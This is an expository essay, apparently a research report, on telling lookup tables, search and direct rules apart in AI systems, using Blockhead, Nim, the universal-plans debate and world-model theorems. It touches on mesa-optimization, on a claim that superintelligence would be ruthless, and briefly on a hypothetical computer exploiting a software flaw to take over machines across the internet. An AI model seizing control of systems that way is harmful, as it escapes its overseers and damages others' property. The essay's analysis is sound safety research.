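Book B is a pamphlet containing a ten-by-ten table of the sums of single digits, with instructions for working through the columns from right to left and carrying. Levesque says that a person who learns Book B has learned to add, even if they have never heard of addition. In Book C, the table is a device that holds the sums of all 10^20 pairs of ten-digit numbers, and the person uses it repeatedly to work down the list. Levesque counts this as adding too, in a number system with ten billion digits instead of ten. If the task were to add just two ten-digit numbers, the person would only be looking up the answer, so whether the device is a complete table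 or part of a procedure depends on the task.

Levesque concludes that anyone who gets these sums right without outside help must be taking the numbers apart and combining partial results, and that any such general procedure deserves to be called addition. The size of Book A does show that the person isn't using it. But the claim that only addition remains depends on what we would call the alternatives, and extending it to Chinese relies on an analogy, since nobody knows what a workable book for Chinese would look like. The room is a clearer example on the question of search, because Book B is a direct rule that handles a task far too big for any table without ever comparing candidate answers.

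### When the size of the program is known

An observer who knows the size of the actual program can set a much tighter limit than physics does. Dowe and Hajek (1997) proposed adding a requirement of this kind in *A computational extension to the Turing Test*. As McDermott describes it, the program must be of reasonable size, so that it has to compress information about the world, and the conversation table would fail. A later version of the proposal has "non-behavioural" in its title, which fits Block's point that a condition on size is a condition on what is inside. The condition is easy to check, though, because someone can read the size of a file without understanding its contents.

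Coding theory gives a minimum size for a table that lists each input beside its output. Count every input and every output as one entry, with N entries in all, and suppose that the i-th distinct string appears m_i times. To save space, the program can replace each string with a code, l_i bits long, so that the table takes up the sum of m_i × l_i bits. The codes can't all be short. If the program is to tell where one code ends and the next begins, their lengths must satisfy the Kraft–McMillan inequality:

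```
sum of 2^(-l_i)  ≤  1
```

A one-bit code uses up half of this allowance, a two-bit code a quarter, and so on. The smallest table uses the whole allowance and gives the shortest codes to the strings that appear most often. Minimizing the total length with a Lagrange multiplier, the usual method for optimizing under a constraint, makes 2^(-l_i) proportional to m_i. The shares must add up to 1 and the m_i add up to N, so 2^(-l_i) = m_i/N, which means that l_i = log2(N/m_i). The table therefore needs at least

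```
sum of m_i × log2(N/m_i)  bits
```

If every entry is different, each m_i is 1 and the minimum is N × log2(N). Suppose a program is 1,000,000 bits long, about 125 kilobytes, and appears to add a thousand zeros to the end of any string it receives. N × log2(N) reaches a million when N is about 62,700. Each tested input accounts for two entries, so about 31,400 correct answers rule out a table. A program that simply adds the zeros stays the same length no matter how many strings the tester tries.

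Unlike Shieber's argument, this one doesn't need random or secret tests. It counts only the inputs the tester tried, so the argument holds even if the programmer saw all the questions in advance. But it needs many more tests, because the answers the tester gets aren't treated as a sample of the answers to untried questions.

The bound assumes that the table spells out its inputs, and many tables don't. The Nim table stores only a byte for each position, not the position itself, because the program can calculate where to look from the heap sizes. Suppose instead that a tester asks yes-or-no questions numbered from one to a million, and half the answers are yes. The formula would rule out a million-bit table after about 53,500 right answers, but a plain list of all the answers, at one bit each, takes exactly a million bits. A careful tester should count only the outputs, and in this example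 would have to ask nearly every question.

### Making the table smaller

To save memory, Block proposes the tree, Basic English and a hybrid of a few trees and ELIZA-style tricks. He adds that the hybrid needn't do better than an ordinary person, since people misread questions, get bored, answer by free association and complain about having to take the test.

In the tree, only the judge's 50 sentences multiply the number of conversations, so 10^15 possible sentences give 10^750 conversations instead of 10^1500. But a judge may also type grammatical nonsense, and if all 10^30 sentences count, the tree is back at 10^1500. Even a very small vocabulary would leave a huge number of conversations. Miller's estimate amounts to about 32 choices for each word, because 32^20 is about 10^30. With only two choices for each word, there would still be about a million 20-word sentences and about 10^301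 possible sequences of 50 of them.

The tricks are harder to assess. McDermott gives the example of a judge who says, "My name is Pradeep", and promises to ask about it later. A complete tree needs a separate subtree for every name the judge might give. A programmer would instead store the name in a labeled memory location, called a register, and use a single subtree that fills in the name when needed. Even if registers could merge 10,000 subtrees into one at each of the 50 turns, shrinking the tree by a factor of 10^200, it would still have about 10^18,150 nodes.

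More tricks might shrink the table further, but McDermott replies that registers, pattern matching and rules that apply to many inputs are ordinary programming. If a machine that uses them is still a lookup table, then any program that could pass the Turing test would count as a complete table plus some tricks. McDermott asks anyone who believes a nearly complete table of practical size is possible to produce one, and notes that the chatbots in Turing test competitions, which use scripts and registers, are easy to expose.

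Block admits that tricks only postpone the exponential growth, and hopes that they postpone it long enough. He has a good reason not to require an intelligent system to avoid such growth altogether, since human minds may only postpone it too. By Shieber's figures, the delay for a complete table is less than a minute. Nobody has a comparable figure for the hybrid, because its size depends entirely on which tricks it uses. Block could still say that a hybrid that passed was unintelligent, but he couldn't say that it was a table. Adding registers doesn't make it a system that searches, either.

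### Inputs people actually give

McDermott's tree covers many messages that no judge would ever send. Without them it would be enormously smaller, but still too large to be practical. At one bit per character, there are about 2^500, or 10^150, typical 500-character messages, compared with McDermott's 10^367. Fifty such messages in a row give about 10^7,500 possible sequences. Shieber's calculation already leaves out the unlikely messages, because its figure of one bit per character measures how unpredictable ordinary English is, not how many strings a person could type.

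Some inputs are much more predictable than ordinary English. A help desk may get the same few hundred questions all day. Suppose that 1,000 stored messages cover 90 percent of what people say at each turn. A table with 1,000 entries can then answer nine out of ten single questions. Likewise, if visitors to Levesque's room kept bringing the same million lists, a book with a million entries would be enough. But for help desk conversations of ten turns, the table needs 1,000^10 = 10^30 entries, and it covers only about 35 percent of those conversations from start to finish.

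Success on everyday inputs can be weak evidence against a lookup table, even when the number of possible inputs is astronomical. The tester has to try long or unusual inputs that the table is unlikely to include, or try so many inputs that the answers alone would take up more space than the program does. For a trained network, the second approach also requires measuring how much information its weights can store.

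### What remains without the table

Where the size argument works, it shows that the system isn't purely a table, but the system may still contain tables. For example, a program can give the square of any whole number's last digit by looking up that digit in a list of only ten answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly notes that even if physics rules out Blockhead, there may be other physically possible ways to simulate intelligence without having it. Counting table entries also doesn't establish which behaviors a small circuit can produce.

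As with the Nim player, ruling out a table doesn't show that a system searches. Suppose a system finds the square root of any perfect square below a trillion. A complete table would need about a million entries. One program tries 1, 2, 3 and so on, squares each number, and stops when the result matches the input. It searches, because it generates candidates and scores them as right or wrong. Another program starts with a guess, divides the input by it, averages the guess and the quotient, and repeats with the average until it settles on the root. This program follows a direct rule and has no candidates to choose among. Either program could fit in 4,000 bits. A few hundred right answers would rule out a pure table of that size, but we couldn't tell from them which program was running.

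## The case that a table only moves the search to an earlier time

If a table lists a million correct square roots, somebody calculated them, by trial or by rule, and the table is a record of that work. Some writers think this changes what the thought experiments about lookup tables prove. If the only way to get a table of good answers is to work the answers out, then perhaps a table only moves the search to an earlier time.

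### Where the good answers came from

Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the best-known version of this argument in *GAZP vs. GLUT* (2008). The GLUT, or Giant Lookup Table, in the essay stores a person's response to every possible sensory input. GAZP is the Generalized Anti-Zombie Principle, which holds, roughly, that tracing talk about consciousness back to its source will lead to something conscious. In philosophy, a zombie behaves exactly like a person but has no experiences. The table looks like a counterexample to the principle because it would produce talk about consciousness just by retrieving stored responses.

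Yudkowsky replies by asking how the table came to match a person. Nearly all tables of that size contain gibberish, so a match is extremely unlikely to arise by chance and needs an explanation. The obvious explanation is that someone took a computational description of a brain, ran it on every input and wrote down the results. In that case, the table's talk about consciousness comes from a conscious process that ran earlier. Yudkowsky compares the table to a cellphone, which can output a philosopher's words without being the philosopher.

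Yudkowsky argues that even if a random process produced the table, whatever selected it from all the possible tables is its real source. If a critic insists that it was selected by pure chance, the critic has selected it by stipulating that outcome. Yudkowsky does grant that a table someone really drew by luck wouldn't be conscious, because there has to be "more to it than inputs and outputs".

The argument works just as well for Nim, where consciousness doesn't come up. Suppose someone fills the five-heap table with random legal moves, and that half the legal moves win from each of the 983,040 winnable positions. This is a generous assumption, since from heaps of 3, 4 and 5, only one of the twelve legal moves wins. The chance of a perfect table is then 1 in 2^983,040, or about 1 in 10^296,000. Nobody who sees a perfect table should believe it was filled at random.

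The table needn't have come from a search. Someone could fill it in using Bouton's XOR rule and never compare two moves. Bouton presumably found the rule by trying out ideas and dropping the ones that failed, but that was a search over possible rules, not over moves. A short rule is also much more likely to arise by chance than a large table. If the rule takes 1,000 bits to write as a program, random bits would produce it about once in 2^1000 attempts, which is hopeless in practice but far likelier than picking a million correct moves by luck. So a perfect table is very good evidence that something worked out the answers, but much weaker evidence that it did so by comparing candidates.

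### The two-way radio

Block agrees that "all the intelligence [his machine] exhibits is that of its programmers." He compares it to a two-way radio, which also gives sensible replies when an intelligent person is at the other end. Both pass on someone else's intelligence, but the person on the radio has to hear a question before answering it, while the programmers never see what the interrogator types. Block concludes that the machine, unlike the radio, has a capacity to reply sensibly. He needs this difference because the view he attacks identifies intelligence with that capacity, so a machine without it wouldn't be a counterexample.

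McDermott argues that it doesn't matter whether the replies are produced before or during the conversation. In his example, an actor pretending to be somebody's aunt answers the judge live, which everyone would call cheating. Next, 10^367 actors each take a different possible opening message and record a reply before the judge types anything. The judge gets the recording that fits, and the actors start on the next turn. The actors then work two turns ahead, then three, until they have recorded replies for the entire tree of possible conversations before the real one begins. McDermott sees no point in this series at which the judge stops talking to the actors, so he disqualifies any table that actors made.

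The last version in the series does differ from the earlier ones, though, because the actors record the whole tree in advance, without hearing anything from the judge. When they are only a few turns ahead, they use the judge's earlier messages to choose which branches to work on. Block pointed to this difference. People can argue about whether it matters for intelligence, but it matters a good deal for search, since the question is when someone compared the candidates. An actor who thinks of three replies and picks the funniest has searched, and in the last version the actors finish all of this searching before the conversation begins.

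### A program with a time limit is already a tree

McDermott has two further arguments meant to show that the table could be as intelligent as a program that thinks. One starts from the time limit. A finite-state machine has a finite number of internal states and a rule that gives the next state and the output for each state and input. Block's conversation tree is such a machine, with a state for each node. An ordinary computer that runs for an hour also passes through finitely many states, and if it keeps track of the conversation, it will almost certainly never return to an earlier one. A diagram of every possible hour-long run is therefore a tree with the same shape as Block's.

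The diagram doesn't specify how the machine gets from one node to the next. Recording the current node takes only about 61,000 bits, or less than eight kilobytes, even with 10^18,350 nodes. If the steps between nodes followed no pattern, the circuits that computed them would be impossibly large. But those bits might hold organized facts, such as the judge's name and the topic of conversation, and an elaborate program might compute the next state from them. So a machine isn't necessarily trivial just because someone can draw it as a giant tree.

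This seems right, and it also holds for search. A game against the minimax program also produces a tree, and the program does all its comparing of moves in the steps between nodes. But the argument doesn't apply to the machine Block actually described, which stores the tree entry by entry.

### Turning a program into a table

McDermott's other argument deals with that machine. Suppose a program converses just as some particular person would. It runs in a loop: it reads a message, reacts using its stored knowledge, updates the knowledge and starts again. McDermott shows how an automatic process could turn this program into a table without anyone imagining a single reply:

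1. Add a clock, so that the loop stops when the hour is up.
2. Replace the general instruction to react with a separate branch for every message the judge could send.
3. In each branch, the message and the stored knowledge are now fixed, so carry out the reaction in advance. The branch shrinks to an instruction to print a certain reply, along with the updated knowledge for the next turn.
4. Copy the loop onto the end of each branch and repeat steps 2 and 3 until the clock runs out everywhere.
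5. Flatten the nested branches into one list, in which each item checks for a whole conversation so far and prints a reply.

The list is a lookup table. The stored knowledge has disappeared, because every way it could affect a reply is already in some entry. Compilers, the programs that translate code into a form a computer can run, routinely make small changes of this kind to save time. Each change keeps the program's replies the same, so McDermott asks at which step an intelligent program would stop being intelligent. He finds no plausible answer, and concludes that if the program had mental states, then so does the table. (He leaves conscious experience aside, and assumes that some program could model a person's thinking in the first place.)

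### What happens to the search

The same process works on the minimax program for Nim. Step 2 produces 1,048,576 branches, one for each position, and every branch still contains the full minimax procedure. In the branch for heaps of 3, 4 and 5, step 3 runs the procedure once, throws away the comparison of moves, and keeps only "first heap, leave 1".

If McDermott's question is about search, then the answer is that the program stops searching at step 3. The change can be gradual, because step 3 deals with one branch at a time, and a half-finished program would search in some positions and not in others. A programmer could also stop partway within each branch, storing whether each position is won or lost but leaving the program to try its moves and look up the resulting positions. That program would still search one move ahead, like Shannon's Nim machine. At every stage, though, the programmer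 could identify the positions where the program still compares moves, and by the end there are none, even though making the table involved search.

A compiler saves time by removing work. If it finds 2 + 3 in a program and replaces it with 5, the new program gives the same result without doing the addition.

McDermott's conclusion about mental states is harder to dismiss. If the original program remembers the judge's name between messages, the table's current place in the tree corresponds to that memory. But the program compares candidates after a message arrives and before it replies, and step 3 leaves nothing in that interval that could correspond to the comparison. Critics can object that the table has only behavioral dispositions. McDermott more or less accepts this, but argues that when only finitely many conversations are possible, a very long list of such dispositions is enough to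 define a belief. Someone could accept his argument about beliefs and still deny that the table searches.

### Three claims about when the search happened

A person who calls a table "stored search" might mean that a search took place somewhere in the system's history, that the system searches when it receives an input, or that it will act like a searcher on untried inputs. The game of Nim shows that some of these claims can be true of a system while others are false. Each of the players below wins from every winnable position with five heaps of up to 15.

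| Player | Search over moves in its history? | Search at run time? | Can play with a heap of 16? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax program | Not needed | Yes | Yes |
| Table made with minimax | Yes | No | No |
| Table made with Bouton's rule | No | No | No |
| Table that came about by chance | No | No | No |
| Bouton's rule | Not needed | No | Yes |

Perfect play makes it nearly certain that the answers came from some process that fits the game. A table filled in by chance is still logically possible, as is the machine Block imagined coming together by cosmic accident. Perfect play also doesn't show whether the process was minimax or Bouton's rule.

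How well the player handles a new input depends on whether the table covers it. The table made with minimax plays as well as minimax in any position it covers, even one that has never come up in a game, because its makers already ran minimax on that position. But an observer who has watched twenty games can't tell which positions the table covers.

The objective can also change. In another version of Nim, whoever takes the last object loses. A programmer can adapt minimax by changing one line, so that an empty board counts as a win for the player whose turn it is. From heaps of 1 and 2, the program will then take the heap of 2 and leave the opponent the last object. The old table still leaves 1 and 1, which now loses. Its makers could have included the choice of game in the input and stored moves for both versions, but only if they had thought of it beforehand.

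### Training as precomputation

Training is a search for weights that score well on some objective, so we know there was a search in a trained network's history without having to infer it from good behavior. But this is true of every trained network, including one that only tells cats from dogs, so we can't use it to work out what a network does at run time. The search in training is also over weights, whereas people who ask if a network searches usually mean a search over moves, plans or replies.

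Training can store the results of that kind of search too. In *Deconfusing direct vs amortized optimization* (2022), the researcher Beren Millidge distinguishes two ways of finding a good response:

```
direct:     for each input x, find the y with the highest score

amortized:  once, find weights w so that f_w(x) is close to
            the best y across many training examples;
            then answer each new x with f_w(x)
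```

"Amortized" is an accounting term for spreading one large cost over many uses. A network that learned to copy minimax's moves would be an amortized policy, since it immediately outputs the move a search would have found. Unlike a table, it gives an answer even for positions outside its training data, though the answer may be bad. Millidge argues that current networks almost certainly can't generalize accurately to inputs arbitrarily far from their training data. A direct optimizer with enough computing time can do things very different from anything it has done before, which makes it more capable in new situations and harder to predict.

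Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, applies Yudkowsky's question about improbability to AI in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026). An AI that could invent new fields of science wouldn't be choosing actions at random, so something must explain how it finds the right ones. Byrnes thinks that in practice it must either search for actions that achieve its goals or imitate people. He attributes the abilities of language models almost entirely to imitation. A commenter objected that reinforcement learning, which trains a model with rewards instead of examples to copy, makes up a growing share of their training.

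That dispute is mostly about where the abilities came from, and settling it wouldn't show when the search happens. Byrnes counts both reinforcement learning and planning as search. But a network can do all its searching during training, by trying many actions and becoming more likely to repeat the ones that earned rewards, and afterwards respond without comparing anything.

### When training should favor search at run time

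Either the training process or the trained network can do the work of finding good actions. Hubinger and colleagues offer a simple model of how training should divide this work. They measure it in bits, one for each time the optimizer cuts the remaining possibilities in half. Suppose training has P bits to spend, and the environment comes in N varieties that each need a completely different policy. Producing a network that can do x bits of optimization at run time costs f(x). Training must spread what is left over all N varieties, but the network can aim all of its x bits at the one it is facing. Each variety therefore gets

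```
(P − f(x)) / N  +  x
```

and training should favor the x that makes this total largest. Another bit at run time is worth having as long as it costs training fewer than N bits. For example, if P is 1,000 and f(x) is x², the best x is N/2. With two varieties, x is 1 and the total is 500.5 bits, hardly better than the 500 that training could supply alone. With 50 varieties, x is 25 and the total is 32.5 bits, compared with 20 from training alone. So the more varied the environment, the more a network gains by searching.

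The argument depends heavily on the assumption that each variety needs a completely different policy. In Nim, by contrast, a single rule, Bouton's, covers every position. Hubinger and colleagues call their model a toy model with questionable assumptions, and this one leaves out the possibility that training might find a direct rule.

Hubinger and colleagues also point out that writing out the path through a long maze takes many instructions, while a program that can solve any maze is fairly short. If training favors short programs strongly enough, it might produce a general maze solver even when the training data contains only one maze. A penalty on running time has the opposite effect because it favors computation done beforehand. They speculate that neither the smallest nor the shallowest circuit that solves a problem can be a mesa-optimizer.

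Even where search would help, training might not produce it, because training improves a network in small steps and part of a search algorithm may be no more useful than none. Millidge adds that a powerful search is hard to build inside a network because a forward pass has a fixed length and doesn't support branching. He sees chain of thought as a way to get a basic form of direct optimization out of a language model despite these limits.

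Recent restatements of the 2019 argument do little to answer the objection that training could produce direct rules instead of search. *Institutional AI* (2026) says that pressure to compress favors optimization algorithms over lookup tables. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) says that searching for a good answer can be better than memorizing one for each situation, even for a network trained to predict the next word. Both compare search only with memorization. A direct rule is also compact and covers many situations, so training could avoid tables without producing search.

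Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, give a more exact account of the role of time. They consider problems where a checker can test any proposed answer, such as proving a theorem with proof-checking software. A program could solve these without learning anything, by trying every possible answer, but this would take exponentially long. What training can add is speed, and they prove that the greatest possible speed-up is

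```
log(speed-up) = I(h : D)
```

where I(h : D) is the information that the solution h shares with the training data D, or roughly how many bits shorter a description of the solution becomes for someone who already has the data. Ten shared bits can make the solver about a thousand times faster. If time costs nothing, the solver has no need to learn, and if time is expensive, it does. This fits Hubinger and colleagues' view that time pressure moves work into training.

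In this account, stored knowledge can shorten a search without replacing it. Achille and Soatto give an example in which a language model looks for the largest zero of x³ + 5x² − 74x + 120. The model recalls a theorem it learned in training, which limits the possible integer zeros to 32 candidates. At run time it tests 1, −1 and 2, and finds that 2 works. It then factors the remaining quadratic and gets 5 as the answer.

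A network can also learn how to run a search. In many earlier systems, a language model suggested changes to a prompt or a program, and a separate algorithm, such as evolutionary search, decided what to explore next. *The Optimizer Is the Agent* (2026) describes a system that replaces this fixed outer procedure with a language model that uses tools and controls the whole loop. The experiments suggest that the strongest models can do a substantial part of what the separate algorithms did. A system that proposes changes, tests them and keeps the best is searching at run time, whatever happens inside each forward pass, and an observer can see this in its log of tool calls without inspecting the weights.

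## The case that most systems are neither tables nor searchers

A program that finds square roots by repeated averaging is neither a table nor a search. People arguing about AI often overlook such programs and assume that anything too small to be a table must be planning its actions. Researchers in robot planning had this argument in the late 1980s and raised most of the relevant points.

### The universal-plans debate

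When Marcel Schoppers published *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments* in 1987, most planning programs took a starting state and a goal and produced a sequence of actions leading from one to the other. Such a plan fails when something unexpected happens. Schoppers proposed giving the planner only the goal and having it prepare a reaction for every situation the robot might meet. If someone sabotaged its work, a robot with this "universal plan" would look at the new situation and take the action prepared for it.

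Matthew Ginsberg, in *Universal Planning* (1989), replied that most such plans would be impossibly large. Ginsberg defined a universal plan as any function from situations to actions that the robot can carry out immediately, so an entry can't tell the robot to stop and think. A robot with n yes-or-no sensors may face 2^n situations. Even if the plan only tells the robot whether to act or wait, there are 2^(2^n) possible plans. The number of different circuits with g logic gates is at most

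```
16^g × (g + n)^(2g + 1)
```

because each gate is one of 16 types, and each of its two inputs, like the circuit's one output, can come from any gate or sensor. Different plans need different circuits, so small circuits soon run out. With 20 sensors, nearly all of the possible plans need 30,000 gates or more. With 40 sensors, they need about 15 billion. Ginsberg concluded that a robot can't just look and then leap. It has to look, think and then leap.

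Ginsberg's test case was stacking nine lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake". The blocks can start in more than 9! = 362,880 arrangements. In another example, a baby keeps moving the blocks. A person would eventually try something new, such as carrying two blocks at once or locking the baby in the bathroom, and Ginsberg saw no reason to think that a compact plan could cover such responses.

The counting argument is sound, but it applies to plans picked at random from all possible plans. David Chapman pointed out in *Penguins Can Make Cake* (1989) that it isn't specific to robots. It shows that almost every function needs a huge circuit, so it would equally show that computers can't process images or business records. They can, because those tasks have structure that a small circuit can exploit. Ginsberg had noticed that the argument also applies to a computer running a planning program, since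 that computer is a collection of gates too. Ginsberg thought it could still plan because the world behaves in predictable ways. But if regularities in the world can keep a planner small, they might also keep a program that doesn't plan small.

### Chapman's other Blockhead

In one day, Chapman wrote a program that solves a harder version of the fruitcake problem. It is also called Blockhead, but it is unrelated to Block's conversation machine and is nearly its opposite, since it stores almost nothing.

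The program copies any stack of labeled blocks. Its visual system keeps five markers on places in the image and reports simple facts about them, such as whether a marker is over a block, the table or empty space. A circuit of 152 gates uses these reports to decide where to move the markers and which block to pick up:

1. Put a marker on any block, move it down until it reaches the table, then jump it from stack to stack until nothing remains to the right. The marker is now at the bottom of the stack to copy.
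2. Find a block with the same label.
3. If other blocks are on top of that one, put them on the table, starting from the top.
4. Move the block to the new stack.
5. Move the first marker up one block. If it is over empty space, stop. Otherwise go back to step 2.

Chapman ran the program with 45 blocks, which can be arranged in 45! (about 10^56) ways, and says it acts correctly in all of them. It follows what this report calls a direct rule. It has no table of arrangements or model of the world, and it never compares possible moves. When it clears a pile of blocks, it doesn't register which blocks they are, because that doesn't affect its next move.

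The 152 gates don't include the visual system, which can find a block with a given label anywhere in the image. In Chapman's program, it did this by reading the simulation's data instead of processing pixels. Ginsberg had already complained about a solution by Nils Nilsson that used sensors designed for the problem, including one that reported how much of "fruitcake" was finished. The complaint applies less to Chapman's program, because its visual operations would be useful for many tasks. A fair count of the program's size would still have to include them, but no plausible count comes near 10^56 entries.

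Chapman's program also doesn't quite fit Ginsberg's definition of a universal plan, which depends only on current sensor readings. The positions of the program's markers are a small memory, so it can react differently to the same image at different times.

*In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches* (Schoppers, 1989) treats a universal plan as a cache, a store of results kept to save time later. The plan stores reactions to classes of situations, which makes the robot faster on average but takes up memory. Schoppers thought both extremes, all storage and all thinking, were undesirable, and argued for somewhat more storage than Ginsberg wanted.

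*Estimating Reaction Plan Size* (Schoppers, 1994) later compared Ginsberg's estimate with the size of real universal plans. A world of N blocks has roughly N^N states, but the paper reports that plans for it grow only as N³. Going from 9 blocks to 18 multiplies the number of states by about 10^14 and the size of the plan by about 8. The plans stay small because they use variables, so a single line such as "if anything is on the block you need, move it to the table" works for whichever block is in the way.

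By the end of 1989 the two sides were closer than the titles of their articles suggest. *Ginsberg Replies to Chapman and Schoppers* (1989) separates plans that specify an action for every situation from plans that cover only some situations and mainly store the results of earlier planning, and says that Chapman seems to accept the distinction. Ginsberg had never objected to preparing for likely events. Chapman admitted that programs like his are bad at solving problems, and that many tasks require making plans. In *Towards Efficient Universal Planning*, Jonsson, Haslum and Bäckström (2000) judged that the debate had settled nothing formally. They proved that universal plans can be fast or small but not always both, unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false.

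Chapman still seems to have been right about Ginsberg's inference. Ginsberg showed that a complete table is hopeless for most tasks and concluded that a robot must think before acting, but Chapman's program neither uses a complete table nor thinks before acting. Ginsberg also suggested that cognitive behavior is the kind that improves with more mental effort. This is a reasonable way to recognize a system that isn't a table, but it doesn't identify search, because the averaging program also improves with every extra step and doesn't search.

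### Rules with small tables inside them

Most programs mix lookup with calculation. *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* (Harwood, 2025) uses coding theory to derive a minimum size for a table. A commenter objected that the line between looking up an answer and calculating it is somewhat arbitrary, and gave two cases that are hard to classify. One program can check whether an answer is right but has no method for finding it directly, so it tries every possible answer in turn. Another divides the input by a fixed number N and looks up the remainder in a list.

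Harwood agreed that there is a spectrum, but proposed that in a true lookup table, someone can point to a row and say which single input it belongs to. A table with compressed rows still passes this test, but a program that takes the remainder fails because many inputs then share a row. Harwood counts such a program as doing some of the calculation itself.

The remainder program illustrates the spectrum. Suppose the inputs are the whole numbers from one to a million. If N is 10, the list has ten rows and each row covers 100,000 inputs. If N is 1,000, each row covers 1,000 inputs. If N is a million, every input has its own row and the program is a complete lookup table. Increasing N gradually turns the rule into a table, and there is no natural place to draw a line between them.

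But the program doesn't search at any value of N, because it never has more than one candidate. The commenter's other program, which tries every answer, does search, and it would still be searching if it checked its candidates against a stored list. It seems better to ask separately how many inputs share each piece of stored information and whether the system compares candidates when it runs. Evidence about a system's size is mainly relevant to the first question.

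| Mechanism | Prepared beforehand | Done when the input arrives | Compares candidates? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete table | An entry for each input | Reads the entry | No |
| Compressed table | A coded entry for each input | Finds and decodes the entry | No |
| Rule with a small table | Entries shared by many inputs | Calculates which entry to use | No |
| Amortized policy | The weights of a network | Runs the network | Not as a visible step |
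| Search with learned judgments | A learned way to score outcomes | Tries actions and scores the results | Yes |

The amortized policy is the hardest to classify, because a network trained to copy a searcher's moves could use any of the other methods in its layers, or none.

A system can also change its method from one input to the next. Nilsson proposed allowing "plan" as one of the actions in a universal plan, so that a robot would react from memory in familiar situations and start its planner in others. Ginsberg saw this as a way of storing plans the robot already had, and doubted that storage was the important problem. Such a robot would search in some situations and not in others, so a tester who tried only familiar ones would never see the planner run.

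Another commenter thought that asking which algorithm a system uses is nearly always more useful than asking whether it uses a table, and added that almost all real programs mix algorithms and tables. Harwood didn't really disagree, and cared about structure mainly because it helps predict what a system will do with untried inputs.

### The agent-like structure problem

If size alone can't show that a system searches, some further fact about its behavior might. In *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (2022), the alignment researcher John Wentworth sets out a more precise successor to Garrabrant's question about agent-like architecture. Suppose a system reliably steers distant parts of the world into a small set of outcomes. The problem is to prove that the probability that it contains a model of the world and a search process approaches 1 as the system gets larger or optimizes harder.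 Thomas Kwa, who wrote the original statement of the problem, offered $5,000 for a proof. Such a result would be a selection theorem, which derives what a system must contain from what it was selected to do.

Wentworth defines "search" differently from Hubinger and colleagues. To Wentworth, listing possible actions and evaluating each one is only "brute-force search". Wentworth's definition of a search process covers any part of the system that accepts a goal from a fairly broad range, returns a plan that achieves it, and interacts with the rest of the system only through those goals and plans. The world model must also be a separate part that takes in observations and answers the search process's queries.

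This definition classifies some systems differently from one based on comparing candidates. A minimax program with the rules for winning at Nim built in compares moves, but it can't accept any other goal, so it probably wouldn't qualify. The standard method for solving simultaneous equations accepts any set of linear equations and solves it without trying candidates, so it arguably would qualify if a set of equations counts as a goal. Even a full proof of Wentworth's conjecture might therefore not show that a system generates and scores candidates.

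Wentworth also explains which attempts would fail. A theorem showing only that a system behaves as if it had a model and a search wouldn't count, because the aim is to learn about internal structure. The environment must allow for facts that the system can't observe, as the real world does. A disproof must rule out every reasonable way of making the claim precise, while a proof needs only one that applies to the real world. Showing that the claim fails for arbitrary computer programs wouldn't be enough, since real agents and environments aren't arbitrary programs.

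One of several counterexamples readers suggested was a computer that waits a day and then uses a hidden software flaw to take over machines across the internet. It has a large effect on distant things without modeling or planning anything. Another reader answered that the attack would stop working as soon as someone fixed the flaw, so the computer doesn't steer the world reliably. That reply makes the premise much more demanding, and to test it, an observer would have to see how the system copes with obstacles its makers didn't expect.

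Another objection, which is harder to answer, is that even excellent steering may not guarantee separate parts for modeling and planning. Suppose an agent first works out which model of the world best fits its data, then uses that model to improve its plan. One reader described an agent that instead samples many possible models, scores each against the data, and adjusts the plan a little for each one, giving more weight to better-scoring models. In the long run it should reach the same plan, though it needs more computation. It never stores a best model or a summary of what it believes. The same reader thought it would be more interesting to prove that the most efficient agents must keep modeling and planning separate.

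### Recovering a model of the world from choices

The best-known theorem in this area is about world models and doesn't cover search. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) consider an environment with finitely many states, where an agent can get from any state to any other. In each state, each action leads to each next state with a fixed transition probability. The agent sees the current state and has at least two actions to choose from. Its policy picks an action based on the history so far and a goal it is given.

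The goals are sequences of steps, such as "eventually reach the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher", and an "or" can join several sequences. The depth n of a goal is the number of steps in its longest sequence. The theorem requires the agent to be competent at all goals up to some depth:

```
agent's chance of success  ≥  (1 − δ) × best possible chance
```

This is the regret bound, and δ measures how far the agent may fall short. Richens and colleagues prove that an observer can then estimate every transition probability P from the policy alone, with an error of at most

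```
sqrt( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )
```

An agent with a δ of 0.5 is guaranteed to succeed at least half as often as the best possible agent. If this guarantee holds for goals of up to 101 steps, the observer can estimate a probability of 0.5 to within 0.1. If it holds for goals of up to 10,001 steps, the estimate is accurate to within 0.01.

The observer gets the estimate by offering the agent a series of either-or goals. Suppose pushing a door opens it 30 percent of the time. The agent must push the door ten times and can aim for either at most r openings or more than r. If r is 2, the chance of at most two openings is 38 percent, so a perfect agent aims for more than two. If r is 3, the chance of at most three is 65 percent, so the agent switches to aiming for at most three. An observer who sees only where the agent switches can conclude that the door opens between about 26 and 36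 percent of the time. More pushes narrow the range. An imperfect agent may switch slightly too early or too late, which makes the estimate less exact.

Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely on some goals, so they didn't meet the theorem's main condition, but a simplified version of the procedure still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error. The procedure can't work for agents that only pursue immediate goals, because such an agent can be optimal while its choices reveal nothing useful about the probabilities.

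### A table that satisfies the theorem

The theorem's conditions apply only to the policy, so a table can meet them. Someone who knows the environment could work out the best action for every combination of goal, current state and progress toward the goal, then store the results. The observer would give this table the same either-or goals, see its choices switch at the same points, and recover the same probabilities.

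A table covering every possible goal would be far too large to build. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, notes that the number of goals grows doubly exponentially with depth. With two states and two actions, his definitions give 48 one-step goals and 2,304 two-step sequences, and there are about 10^693 ways to choose which of those sequences to join with "or". But Richens and colleagues say that their proof uses only a small set of goals, about n for each transition. The environment in their experiment has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 possible transitions. With 50 either-or goals for each, the agent faces 100,000 choices, which a table could store in 12.5 kilobytes at one bit per choice. To carry out those choices, the agent would need another 400 entries listing which action to take from each state to reach each destination.

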